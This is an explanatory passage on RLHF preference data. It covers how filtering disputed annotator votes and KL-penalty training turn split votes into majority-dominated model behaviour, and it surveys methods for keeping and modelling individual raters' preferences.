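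The choice of pairs mattered as well as the number. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 63.7% with the filter and 60.3% with a random filter of the same size, both with weighting. But for Tülu 3, weighting without any filter gave the best average.

The distinctive pairs may not reflect cultural differences. The OpenAssistant model was wrong on more than 40% of pairs, and many of those errors may be misjudgments that people in any country would reject. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with a general model doesn't show that a preference reflects an authentic cultural value, and that treating a country as one culture can hide minorities within it. The samples are also small. A country with 21 participants would have about three people in the test set.

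*MixDPO* gives some support to weighting. It treats preference strength as varying across the dataset and gives weak or ambiguous preferences less influence. On PRISM, this increased the average margin across demographic groups, with each group counted equally, so down-weighting uncertain pairs doesn't always work against smaller groups. However, a wider margin doesn't necessarily mean that more of a group's choices are predicted correctly, and Imai and colleagues base the comparison on 425 test examples per dataset.

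### How training turns 60/40 into 57 to 1

A model may not reflect a dispute even if the disputed pairs are kept in its training data. If people split 60/40 between a blunt answer and a gentle one, a reward model calibrated to votes learns a margin of log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds of the blunt answer over the gentle one by 1.5^(1/β).

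If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, a penalty of strength 1 produces a 60/40 split, the same as the vote. At a strength of 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1. The table shows how often the ideal trained model gives that answer.

| Penalty strength β | Vote of 51/49 | Vote of 60/40 | Vote of 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
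| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, even a 51/49 vote produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. The same calculation applies to DPO, for which *MixDPO* describes a penalty coefficient of 0.1 as a common default.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the original model can also distort this formula's result. If the original model gives the gentle answer 90% of the time, a model trained with a penalty of strength 1 gives the blunt answer only 14% of the time, although most people prefer it. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the original model almost never gives one of the answers and training can't restore it.

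In tests on two language models, the original model often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability. This could happen even if the model didn't hold a one-sided view. A long response has a much lower probability than a short one because more word probabilities are multiplied together, and many differently worded responses can express the same opinion.

This calculation changes what we should expect a filter to do. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the blunt or the gentle answer, and the penalty strength is 0.1.

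- **Keep all the votes.** The trained model gives the blunt answer 98.3% of the time.
- **Discard the whole pair.** Training provides no direct information about this choice, so the model may stay near 50%.
- **Discard only the votes for the gentle answer.** The loss keeps pushing the margin up, and the blunt answer approaches 100%.

An agreement filter that removes the whole pair could therefore leave the model more varied than training on the pair would. But reward models generalize, so if the model learns from other pairs that blunt answers are better, it will prefer the blunt answer here too, without the dissenting 40% of votes that would have limited the margin. Which effect is larger depends on the remaining data. Removing only the dissenting votes is the worst option, and a filter that discards labels inconsistent with its reward model's predictions can do this.

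Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for variety. The ideal model then gives each response a probability proportional to e^score, which reproduces the 60/40 vote regardless of the original model's probabilities. The smaller of their two models produced unnatural text because the new objective no longer kept it close to ordinary language. They fixed this by applying the variety reward only to responses to which the original model gives a reasonably high probability. The corrected method reduced the mismatch between the reward model's preferences and the language model's by 29% and 41% in their two tests.

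The method matches the votes only if the reward model is calibrated to individual votes. If the model's margins were three times too large, the method would turn the 60/40 vote into 77/23.

Matching the split in votes also satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users prefer a blunt answer and a model gives one to 60% of users at random, the chance that a user gets the answer they prefer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If the model always gives the blunt answer, the chance is 60%. Reproducing the split keeps both views in the model's answers, but satisfying both groups requires knowing which user wants which answer.

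### Training on every vote may still favor the majority

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether classifiers learn minority judgments when developers keep annotators' disagreements in the training data. It used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. One model learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. A third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them to make a prediction.

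All three models matched the majority label on 80% to 83% of posts where the annotators agreed. On disputed posts, the first two models matched it 58% of the time and the third 55%. Each model matched a dissenting annotator on about 30% of disputed posts, so keeping the votes hardly changed which annotators the models matched.

Accuracy against majority labels is a poor test of whether a model represents minorities, because a model that matched the dissenters more often would score lower. The third model also discarded much of what it had learned about individuals when it averaged their outputs. The separate outputs did make the model less overconfident. On posts that split annotators between hateful and offensive, its average confidence when wrong was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

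Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm. They present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis because a classifier isn't a reward model.

### When everyone should get the same answer

A model sometimes needs one consistent policy, and safety refusals are the clearest case. If 40% of annotators would allow a dangerous request and the model helps 40% of the time at random, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting help at least once. For people who keep asking, this is almost as permissive as always helping. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that a shared standard may be appropriate for safety, although its main purpose is to represent differing preferences.

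A developer who needs one policy still has to decide which responses are acceptable. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. A developer could consult the full range of votes, choose a limit and explain the choice. Filtering out disputed pairs also affects the limit, but the developer may not notice.

Consistent labels are also appropriate when annotators apply a specific written standard. Jin and colleagues defend their agreement filter on these grounds. Before applying it, they removed 23% of samples because the written criterion was too vague or too specific. Disagreement about whether a response meets a clear criterion is more likely to be an error than disagreement about which response is more helpful. But Munir and colleagues warn that discarding divergent labels automatically raises agreement scores.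 High agreement after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the standard was clear.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged the same three responses to each prompt, and each person could accept any number of them. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most popular response would discard at least one other that most of the panel accepted.

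The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each acceptance were independent and had that probability, two or more responses would win a majority on about 80% of prompts. The study therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but the 79% figure doesn't show that they were applying different cultural perspectives.

Some disputes also have a better solution than choosing a side. Chua and colleagues cite Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An answer that explains both dates could satisfy people who would disagree about an answer giving only one.

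### Keeping individual votes

Most remedies require a record of how each annotator voted. The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only the average of several annotators' scores. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a recent update includes the individual ratings, which lets researchers study disagreements and train reward models that represent them.

Vote shares without voters' identities are not enough to determine which preferences go together, and a model needs that information to serve individuals. If 100 people split 60/40 on each of two questions, the two majorities could be the same 60 people, or they could have as few as 20 people in common.

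The ensemble method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses only vote shares, and the paper proves that a small set of reward functions can match them approximately. A small set is enough because, if a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared gap between their vote share and the population's would be at most 1 / (4k). With 25 people, the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points, however large the population.

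Language models each trained on a different reward function would then give a range of answers. A developer could show users several answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request. The paper also proves that the developer can remove reward functions with extreme preferences without losing much accuracy. This gives some control over which views the system represents, but someone still has to decide what counts as extreme.

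### Adjusting for each rater

Some disagreement comes from how people use a rating scale. One person may give a good answer 70 and another 90, even though both would rank a set of answers in the same order. *PEBS* (Raj) corrects for this after training by fitting a separate adjustment for each rater, which shifts and stretches the reward model's scores to match that person's ratings.

A few ratings give an unreliable estimate of a person's habits, so the method pulls each adjustment toward the population average. In a simplified version, suppose raters' average levels vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. If someone's first four ratings average 12 points above what the reward model predicts, half of the difference is probably noise, and the best estimate of their offset is 6 points. After 16 ratings with the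 same average, the estimate rises to 9.6.

Raj reports that these adjustments reduced prediction error on PRISM by 8.6% compared with using one adjustment for everyone. The method gave a 9.7% improvement on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. It doesn't require retraining the reward model.

Stretching a reward model's scores by a different positive factor for each rater is useful for separating strict raters from lenient ones, but it can't represent most disputes about which of two responses is better. Like temperature scaling, it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a model that scores a blunt answer above a gentle one will still do so for raters who prefer the gentle one.

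### Separate reward models for groups or individuals

A reward model can predict opposite preferences only if it can rank the same responses differently for different people. One way to do this is to train a separate model for each group, as Oh and colleagues did for countries. But people within a group also disagree, and small groups provide little data.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to share data between individuals by training a small number of basic reward functions on everyone's votes. Each person then gets a set of weights on those functions that add up to 1. Suppose one function scores the blunt answer 1 and the gentle answer 0, and another does the reverse. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers the blunt answer by 0.4, and swapping the weights reverses the preference. The method uses these personal reward models as a jury, so a developer can consult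 them without building a separate chatbot for every user.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* warns that extreme personalization of reward models can create echo chambers and reinforce biases, which is one reason it favors a small shared set of reward functions.

Filtering out disputed pairs would also remove the data most useful to these methods. If everyone prefers the same response in every remaining pair, the votes provide almost no information about how people's weights differ. A developer who wants a single reward model can filter a copy of the dataset and keep the original votes. At 50 cents a vote, collecting five new votes on each of 10,000 deleted pairs would cost $25,000.
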